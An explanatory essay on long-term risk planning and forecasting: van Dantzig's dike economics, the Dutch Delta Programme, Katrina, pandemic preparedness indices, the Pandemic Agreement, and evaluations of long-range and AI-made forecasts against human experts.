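Suppose the government raises a dike by X metres, at a cost of k per metre. Let p be the yearly chance that the sea overtops the present dike. By Wemelsfelder's line, the higher dike has a yearly chance of p·e^(−αX), where α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. If a flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, the expected loss is pV·e^(−αX) a year. To cover that loss every year, the government would need a reserve large enough to pay it out of interest. At an interest rate of δ, the reserve is pV·e^(−αX)/δ. The total cost is therefore

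kX + pV·e^(−αX)/δ,

plus a fixed starting cost that doesn't affect the best height. The total is lowest when the last centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = αpV·e^(−αX)/δ, and rearranging gives

X = (1/α) · ln(αpV/(δk)).

Van Dantzig published these values for the most populous part of the country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
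| **α** | How quickly floods become rarer with height | 2.6 per metre |
| **p** | Yearly chance of a flood with the existing dikes, at 4.25 metres | 0.0038, or about 1 in 260 |
| **V** | Value of everything behind the dikes | 10 billion guilders |
| **δ** | Interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth | 2 percent a year |
| **k** | Cost of each extra metre | 42 million guilders |

The expression inside the logarithm is about 118, so X is 4.77/2.6, or 1.83 metres. Raising the dikes that much costs 77 million guilders and cuts the expected loss from 38 million guilders a year to about 320,000. The yearly chance of a flood falls to about 1 in 31,000.

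These values were deliberately pessimistic. Van Dantzig also allowed for the slow sinking of the dikes and doubled V to cover deaths and disruption, which gave a total height of 6.73 metres. He thought that about 6 metres was reasonable, because the pessimistic values were unlikely to all be right at once.

The rule's inputs are uncertain, but because of the logarithm, a government could still act sensibly on poor estimates. Doubling V adds only 27 centimetres to the dike's height, and a tenfold error in V changes the recommended height by less than 90 centimetres.

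The rule treats one enormous loss as no worse than many small ones with the same average, though van Dantzig pointed out that a country that lost enough land might lack the means to recover. It also gives no value for a human life. Doubling V would have valued each life lost in 1953 at about a million guilders (the paper prints 100,000, which appears to be an error). Van Dantzig thought even the smaller figure was too high for a general norm, but any sum that people would accept as a norm would hardly have raised the dikes. He concluded that the responsible authorities would have to choose the multiplier, much as someone has to choose the goal of an economic plan.

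He also made a mistake that affected Dutch policy for decades. His solution restores the same flood probability each time workers raise the dikes. But if the wealth behind a dike doubles while the probability stays the same, the expected loss doubles too. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam (2006) found that the legal standards of the time were based on an incomplete and incorrect method. Eijgenraam later explained that a growing country should keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, so the probability of a flood should fall as wealth grows.

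### The Delta Programme in 2026

Dutch law sets a maximum flood probability for each stretch of dike. The standards, which took effect in 2017, aim to limit the yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone living behind the dikes by 2050. They are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. A delta commissioner proposes a programme of work every year, and a separate Delta Fund pays for much of it. Elected water boards, some of which date back to the Middle Ages, maintain most of the dikes and raise their own taxes. The Netherlands therefore has an accepted authority and a way to prevent free riding.

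Even so, the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* puts the money available until 2050 at €27.4 billion, against €30.8 billion needed. The fund also isn't fully protected from other demands on the budget. According to the government's budget site Rijksfinanciën in 2026, the fund's cash no longer matched its planned work, partly because compensation for rising prices had been withheld.

In September 2026 the Dutch delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, delivered a six-yearly review. The Netherlands spends about 1 percent of GDP (€11 billion a year) on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation. Verdaas wants at least 2 percent, and expects some damage even then, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Fresh water has had less success than flood defence. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026)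 found that nearly three quarters of the measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 ran late, and criticised the minister for giving too little direction. Part of the reason may be that the Dutch have no freshwater disaster to remember like the 1953 flood.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, officials from about fifty American organisations spent five days in Louisiana rehearsing their response to an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans.

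| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 |
|---|---|
| Water pours over the levees and floods the city | About 80 percent of the city flooded, largely because floodwalls broke |
| More than a million people leave | More than a million people left |
| The storm destroys 500,000 to 600,000 buildings | The storm destroyed about 300,000 homes or made them uninhabitable |
| More than 60,000 people die | Fewer than 2,000 people died |

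The exercise overestimated deaths by a factor of more than thirty, partly because more people drove out in time than the planners had assumed. The planners also missed an engineering error that caused floodwalls on two canals to give way before the water reached the top. Still, the forecast was easily good enough to act on.

The planners used the exercise to draft plans for search and rescue, shelter and medical care, and some of these helped when Katrina struck in 2005. But they had barely begun to plan how to evacuate the roughly 100,000 people in New Orleans without cars. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which paid for the exercise, had postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money. During Katrina, tens of thousands of people waited days for buses at the city's stadium and convention centre. Congress had approved a stronger levee system in 1965, after an earlier hurricane, but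 it was still unfinished forty years later.

Congress then paid about $14 billion for new defences designed for a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The Delta Commission had chosen 1 in 10,000 for the most populous part of the Netherlands. Some difference makes sense, because under van Dantzig's rule dikes should be higher where more wealth is at risk. But Congress took its figure from the threshold for federal flood insurance, not from a calculation like his.

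### Whether voters reward prevention

The United States spends far more on repairing disaster damage than on preventing it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that only 3 percent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness. Other estimates, using different definitions, put relief spending at two to fifteen times prevention spending.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, offer an explanation for why governments underinvest in preparedness. They compared presidential votes with federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties, using elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness made no difference to its vote, on average. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage before the next election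 and about $15 in total.

On these figures, even a politician who cared only about the next four years would save voters money by spending on preparedness, so impatience can't be the whole explanation. Healy and Malhotra suggest several others. Relief goes to particular people as cheques, while preparedness mostly pays for things that everyone shares. Reporters cover rescues more than drainage works, and people can't see the flood damage that a levee prevented.

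Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that voters care about preventing disasters. In two national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. They also preferred candidates who had spent on prevention to those who had spent on relief, and many brought up prevention before the interviewers did. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

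These findings are compatible because a survey tells people what each candidate has spent, while few voters in a real election know. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, the conflict of interest between politicians and the public comes from ignorance on both sides, and publicity might reduce it, which is more hopeful than the view that voters are short-sighted. But the surveys can't show that voters would keep rewarding prevention through years without a disaster.

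### Pandemic exercises before 2020

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics too. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, and the exercise's report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had completed fewer than half of the report's recommendations. From January to August 2019, the American exercise Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants couldn't agree on which agency was in charge and found that the country couldn't quickly make enough masks. The government had also used up much of its mask stockpile in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced it. In October 2019, Event 201, a privately organised exercise in New York, simulated a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus.

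British planners prepared mainly for influenza, and they gave more thought to coping with a large epidemic than to stopping one. But masks, hospital staff and a clear chain of command would have helped against almost any respiratory disease.

South Korea did much better, but like the Dutch, it was preparing for a kind of disaster it had recently suffered. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there and embarrassed the government, which then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown coronavirus, and within weeks they were using what they had practised.

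### The preparedness rankings and COVID-19

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. According to *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, the American death rate from COVID-19 was more than twice the global average.

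Early studies found that countries with higher preparedness scores had more deaths. This was partly misleading, because countries with good health systems count deaths more completely and tend to have older populations. The result also depended on timing. Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain early in the pandemic. By July 2021 the correlation was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

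Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) made the most influential criticism of preparedness scores in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. They studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as age, income, altitude and season. None of the preparedness indices had a meaningful relationship with infections or with the share of infected people who died, but higher trust was associated with fewer infections. They estimated that the world might have had 13 percent fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 percent fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people.

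Bollyky and colleagues say that these estimates hold only if trust causes the difference. A causal effect is plausible, because countries with more trust also had higher vaccination rates where vaccines were widely available. But government competence could explain both the trust and the low infection rates. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) found partial support for the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*. They used excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number and include those not recorded as COVID-19. They divided each country's total by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. For example, a country with 10,000 excess deaths that would have had 20,000 at American rates scores 0.5. The index's correlation with deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment for age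 and −0.39 after it, and the negative relationship remained after adjusting for income. The United States still did badly, with the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

This defence depends heavily on which estimates of excess deaths one uses. The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website.

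In a later study, *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated islands from other places. Outside islands, higher scores predicted fewer deaths, even after controlling for income and corruption. On islands, scores didn't predict deaths, and the average death rate was less than a third as high, probably because islands could close their borders. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used death registrations from 59 countries and also found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analyzed rich and emerging economies separately, but splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any relationship harder to detect, so the weaker link doesn't prove that preparation is useless.

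The part of the index that covers what it calls the risk environment, including government effectiveness, public confidence and inequality, did well in all three of these studies. In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, it was the only part whose link with deaths remained through every change of data. Laboratories and written plans probably help, but less in a country where agencies quarrel over who is in charge and many people ignore their advice.

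### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It can't take effect yet because they haven't agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, as well as the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them.

The dispute is a commitment problem. A country that finds a new virus is asked to hand over samples and genetic data at once, and any vaccines come later, when rich countries want them too. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO's laboratories because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly two decades later, Indonesia told the negotiators that no country wants to depend on charity in a pandemic.

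African countries have proposed that countries or regions keep control of the samples and data, and that a manufacturer get access only after signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. Opponents argue that companies can often get a virus's genetic sequence elsewhere, so they could easily avoid the contract. A slow system could also delay vaccines for everyone.

The negotiators met again in November 2026, and their Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so even a completed agreement would not include one of the largest vaccine producers.

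### Planning without a single forecast

Britain's focus on influenza shows the danger of preparing for one predicted disaster. Since the 1990s, researchers at RAND have developed methods for what they call deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even the right model. They use a computer to test a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. Louisiana used a RAND flood model for its 2012 coastal plan.

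This can make a forecast less important. Suppose a town can build a low dike for 40 million euros or a high one for 80 million. It can also build a low dike on a wide base for 50 million and raise it later for another 45 million if necessary. If the sea rises fast, a low dike that the town can't raise will lead to 200 million in damage.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Most the town could regret |
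|---|---|---|---|
| **Low dike** | 40 | 240 | 160 |
| **High dike** | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| **Low dike on a wide base** | 50 | 95 | 15 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan for that future. The wide base is never the cheapest choice in hindsight, but its regret is at most 15 million. It also has the lowest average cost if the probability of a fast rise is between about 6 and 67 percent, so two experts who put that probability at 10 and 60 percent could recommend the same dike.

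Dutch flood planners use an approach called adaptive pathways. They map out possible measures, estimate the conditions under which each will stop working, and decide which signs should prompt a switch to the next. The Maeslantkering, a storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, was designed for a sea-level rise of about half a metre. Nobody knows when the sea will reach that level, but a replacement will take decades to plan and build, and Co Verdaas, the Dutch Delta Commissioner, wants preparations to begin now.

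There is little good evidence on these methods. Most of the evidence comes from computer models, and few of the plans have run long enough to test. The methods also depend on a future government acting when the warning sign appears, and the American and British governments failed to act after their exercises.

### Laws for future generations

Some governments have tried to solve this problem by law. The best-known example is Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to advise them. Public bodies have to respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but they can reject them if they explain why.

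Supporters often credit the Act for the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway around Newport, which the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister also cited the cost, so he might have cancelled it anyway. Also in 2019, a judge rejected a challenge to a school closure and described the Act as deliberately vague and aspirational. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the Act, but not yet systematically. Because such audits examine how officials work, they can't show whether people in 2050 will be better off.

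Bodies of this kind are also easy to weaken. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary reduced its independent ombudsman for future generations to a deputy's post in 2012. The Dutch delta commissioner has a stronger position, with a dedicated fund and legal standards for dikes that engineers can check. Benefit to future generations is harder to check, because a minister can claim it for almost any decision.

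## Long-range forecasts checked against what happened

Nobody can yet check whether the Welsh Act will help people in 2050, but we can now check many old forecasts about 2000 or 2022. These help show how well skilled people can predict the distant future. Climate models have done well over several decades, but they mostly forecast physics. Long-range forecasts about politics, technology or the economy depend on what people will do, which climate modellers often struggled to predict.

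### Why the record is hard to read

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants that may take decades to produce results, so it wanted to know how much to trust long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that someone had scored for accuracy, and commissioned researchers to score more. He learned little, mostly because the original forecasts were so hard to score.

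Many forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable". A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of CO2 by 2000 is much more useful, because we can see that it was slightly too high (the figure was about 370). Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers found city counts only for other years.

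Few forecasters stated probabilities. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50 percent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90 percent. Readers can't tell which from words such as "likely". In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

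Long-range forecasts also rarely have a baseline to compare them with. Anyone can build a perfect record by making easy forecasts, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. To know whether a forecast was difficult, we would need to compare it with a simple trend line or a poll of educated people from the same year, and usually nobody took such a poll.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. He noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with believers citing a few successes and skeptics a few failures.

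### Technology in the year 2000

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became the best-known work of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 percent of the forecasts met his threshold for accuracy, an average rating of at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

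The experts gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, missile defence, and mining with nuclear explosives. The mining forecast failed partly because of public opposition, which, along with fallout, was largely why the United States dropped nuclear excavation in the 1970s after testing it.

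Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83 percent likely. Getting 45 percent right at that level of confidence is worse than untrained people usually do on general-knowledge quizzes.

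It's harder to say whether 45 percent was a bad score. Some of the forecasts were bold, others were so vague that the experts disagreed about them ("new techniques for keeping physically fit"), and an invention that arrived in 2005 counted as a miss. Kahn and Wiener were far too sure of themselves, but we can't tell whether they knew more than other informed people in 1967.

### The Limits to Growth

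*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Many people remember it as a failed prophecy of doom. Jonah Sinick, who reviewed historical forecasts for MIRI in 2013, at first thought its predictions were mostly wrong, and noted that the oldest author was 31 and that none had credentials in long-term forecasting. He changed his mind after reading the book, its critics and its defenders, and concluded that people on both sides had seriously misrepresented it.

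The book's treatment of metals shows how this could happen. Suppose known reserves of a metal would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows by a fraction r each year. Total use over T years is then (e^(rT) − 1)/r times today's annual use. Setting that equal to s and solving for T gives

T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) calculated that known chromium reserves would last 420 years at the current rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. With that growth, five times the reserves would last 154 years, only 59 years longer. For gold, the same calculations gave 9 years, or 29 with five times the reserves. Critics took the 9-year figure as a prediction that the world would run out of gold by 1981. The book was illustrating how exponential growth in use depletes a fixed stock, and it acknowledged that known reserves would increase.

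*The Limits to Growth* mainly claimed that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Critics such as the economist Julian Simon argued that people would replace scarce resources with others, but Sinick found that the book discusses substitution at length. He judged that it made no significant predictions that had turned out to be wrong.

In 2008 Graham Turner of CSIRO compared the model's scenarios with thirty years of data. The data fitted the "standard run", in which nobody changes course and growth ends in collapse, better than they fitted two more hopeful scenarios. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used a later version of the model and found that the data fitted two scenarios about equally well, one ending in collapse and the other in a decline softened by new technology.

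These comparisons only weakly support the prediction of collapse. The scenarios look much alike while growth continues and differ mainly afterwards, so most of the data so far doesn't distinguish between them. Sinick seems right that the critics misread the book. But avoiding failed predictions is a lower standard than forecasting well, and the book's conditional claim about 2100 has hardly been tested yet.

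Simon's 1980 bet with the ecologist Paul Ehrlich was a much clearer test, because the forecast was precise and both men had money at stake. Simon bet that the prices of five metals, adjusted for inflation, would be lower ten years later. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid him $576. But the economist Katherine Kiel and two colleagues later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon may have understood markets better than Ehrlich did, but he was also lucky that the bet covered the 1980s.

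### Automation, and plans that nobody can check

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1950 that automatic machines would be widely used within ten to twenty years. He expected that, unless society prepared, they would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. American unemployment was 3.5 percent in 1969, compared with about 25 percent in 1933.

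Sinick thought Norbert Wiener's concerns looked naive, and that better habits of thought would have produced a better forecast even at the time. Wiener seems to have relied on one big idea and changed his views little as evidence came in. This is a fair criticism of his timing, since he saw which tasks machines could take over but gave too little weight to the new work that a richer economy would create. MIRI added that the mass unemployment he feared may still happen eventually.

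Long-term plans are harder to judge than forecasts, because we have to know what would have happened without them. The economist Lant Pritchett told the charity evaluator GiveWell that a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation had influenced most of the key people behind India's recovery from its 1991 economic crisis. By his account, the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years but may eventually have been worth trillions of dollars. Sinick couldn't find a source to check the story against. He also looked at China's one-child policy and concluded that working out whether it did more good than harm would take many hours of research. MIRI had examined only a few cases by then and drew no confident conclusions about long-range planning.

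### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the problems that Muehlhauser lists. From the 1980s he asked experts for probabilities on precise questions, then waited to see what happened. His 2005 book found that experts beat random guessing but struggled to beat well-read outsiders and simple extrapolation. The book is famous for a harsher version of this finding, that experts barely beat a chimpanzee throwing darts, which is how Harford (2026) sums it up in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock says this version is an exaggeration. The book also had almost no results for forecasts beyond five years.

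Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published those results in 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. The 1997 group also judged how likely various borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. Of the 47 forecasters, 15 specialized in nuclear weapons and 9 in borders or secession. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

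Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, the nuclear specialists put North Korea's chance of going nuclear within 25 years at 72 percent on average. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so a forecast of 72 percent scores (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08. The other forecasters averaged 52 percent, which scores 0.23. If North Korea had never tested a bomb, the 72 percent forecast would have scored 0.52.

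Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90 percent on each of their 100 innovations, they would have scored 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is much worse. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

| Average Brier score over all three periods | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
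| **Specialists** | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| **Other forecasters** | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| **Always stating the true overall frequency** | about 0.077 | 0.128 |

Both groups beat the rule in the last row, even though it relies on how often these events happened, which nobody knew in 1988. The specialists did clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons, but the two groups did not differ significantly on borders.

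A second measure takes random pairs of countries, one that went nuclear and one that didn't, and counts how often the forecasters had given the first a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time. The nuclear specialists were right 98 percent of the time at five years and 97 percent at 25 years, while the other forecasters fell from 93 to 89 percent. On borders, the figure fell from about 86 to 75 percent.

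### Why specialists won on only one topic

The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular but not obvious. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for each of them. But borders change for many different reasons, and someone who knows Quebec well may know little about Eritrea.

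Etel Solingen, who studies nuclear proliferation, suggested that the generalists reasoned too simply from states' fear of their neighbours. A theory of world politics popular at the time held that a capable state with dangerous neighbours will sooner or later want its own bomb. Tetlock and colleagues replied to these commentators in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, where they compared the average 25-year forecasts for each country.

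| Country | Specialists | Other forecasters | Went nuclear by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pakistan** | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| **North Korea** | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| **Iran** | 52% | 46% | No |
| **Iraq** | 37% | 49% | No |
| **Saudi Arabia** | 6% | 14% | No |
| **Japan** | 5% | 10% | No |

The pattern mostly fits Solingen's idea. The generalists gave too much weight to countries that had a motive and too little to those that were building a bomb. The specialists also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the American alliances that gave countries such as Japan a reason not to build one. Iran was the specialists' worst miss, though they may have been nearly right. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead grew slightly.

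Nuclear specialists also came closest to adjusting their forecasts correctly for longer periods. If a country has a 10 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most forecasters raised their five-year figure too little for the 25-year forecast.

The questions were easy, because borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and "no change" is usually right. Tetlock and colleagues chose such questions deliberately to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they concede that the easy questions and the placid period favored the forecasters. Comparing the forecasters with a rule that always predicts the true overall frequency partly addresses this problem, because a forecaster can't beat that rule just by expecting little to happen.

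The small number of events is a bigger worry. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear, and the first two tested within weeks of each other. The statistical tests overstate the strength of the result because they count forecasts about the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate evidence. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war by 2022. Specialists put it at 11 percent, and the rest put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better only because no war broke out, so it is hard to know which group judged the risk better.

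Expertise doesn't always improve forecasts, even over shorter periods. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Tetlock found the first superforecasters in a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, in which most questions were about events one to six months ahead.

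### AI forecasters against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and similar sites. ForecastBench converts a Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50 percent gets 50. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

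In July, the institute had announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. The leading system, from a company called Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time. A few months earlier, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026.

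Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, both of which improve accuracy. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute admits becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

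A competition with live human opponents avoids this problem, and its results have moved the same way. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly has professional forecasters and AI systems compete on the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best systems by only 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be due to luck. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

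The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He isn't neutral, because he now works with an AI forecasting company, but Good Judgment isn't neutral either. The evidence from Metaculus makes the frozen baseline a much less important objection than it was in July.

Good Judgment's other objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the price from ten days before forecasts are due, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting that price unchanged would earn an index of about 70.9 on these questions. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse than that. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored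 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it.

With so many entries, a few would beat the market price by luck, and after correcting for this Dominus found none that clearly did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, at 76.6 and 75.6. Other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so it is fair to test them on their own, and both then did significantly better than the price. Copying the price therefore explains most of the entries' scores, but probably not the leader's. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and their score rests on only 57 market questions.

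### Forecasts of AI progress

AI has also been unusually hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems** | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
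| **Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics** | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median answer from more than a thousand researchers in December 2024. AI seems to have solved such a problem about 28 years earlier than the median date. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

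Todd gives two reasons for his errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he assumed it would partly slow down again. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a small step, when scores at that stage tend to double at a steady rate, to 8 and then 16 percent.

Saying that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is a little too strong, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasters missed badly on only one test, which measures hacking skill. Some people also expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Most forecasters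 were right that AI would not have large effects on employment and economic output by now. Nearly all the misses in the table also stem from one faster trend, so they aren't independent.

Although superforecasters have the best record on ordinary political questions, they did worse here than people who knew the field. Starting from how often something has happened in the past is usually a good way to forecast, but it works poorly when the underlying process is speeding up.

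### From months to decades

Nobody has tested AI systems on questions that take decades to resolve. Asking one in 2026 to forecast 2015 as if it were 1990 doesn't work well, because its training data includes what happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. The forecasts agree, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and we won't know until 2040.

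The results of Tetlock's nuclear specialists suggest that short-range skill is a useful sign of long-range skill when the causes are regular. The specialists were more accurate than non-specialists at five years and still more accurate at 25. On borders, where specialists had no advantage, errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most over the longest period, probably because more of the disagreement was random by then. AI can produce such averages easily. But good results on questions about next month's prices or elections are weak evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented events decades away, such as the effects of a new technology on politics.

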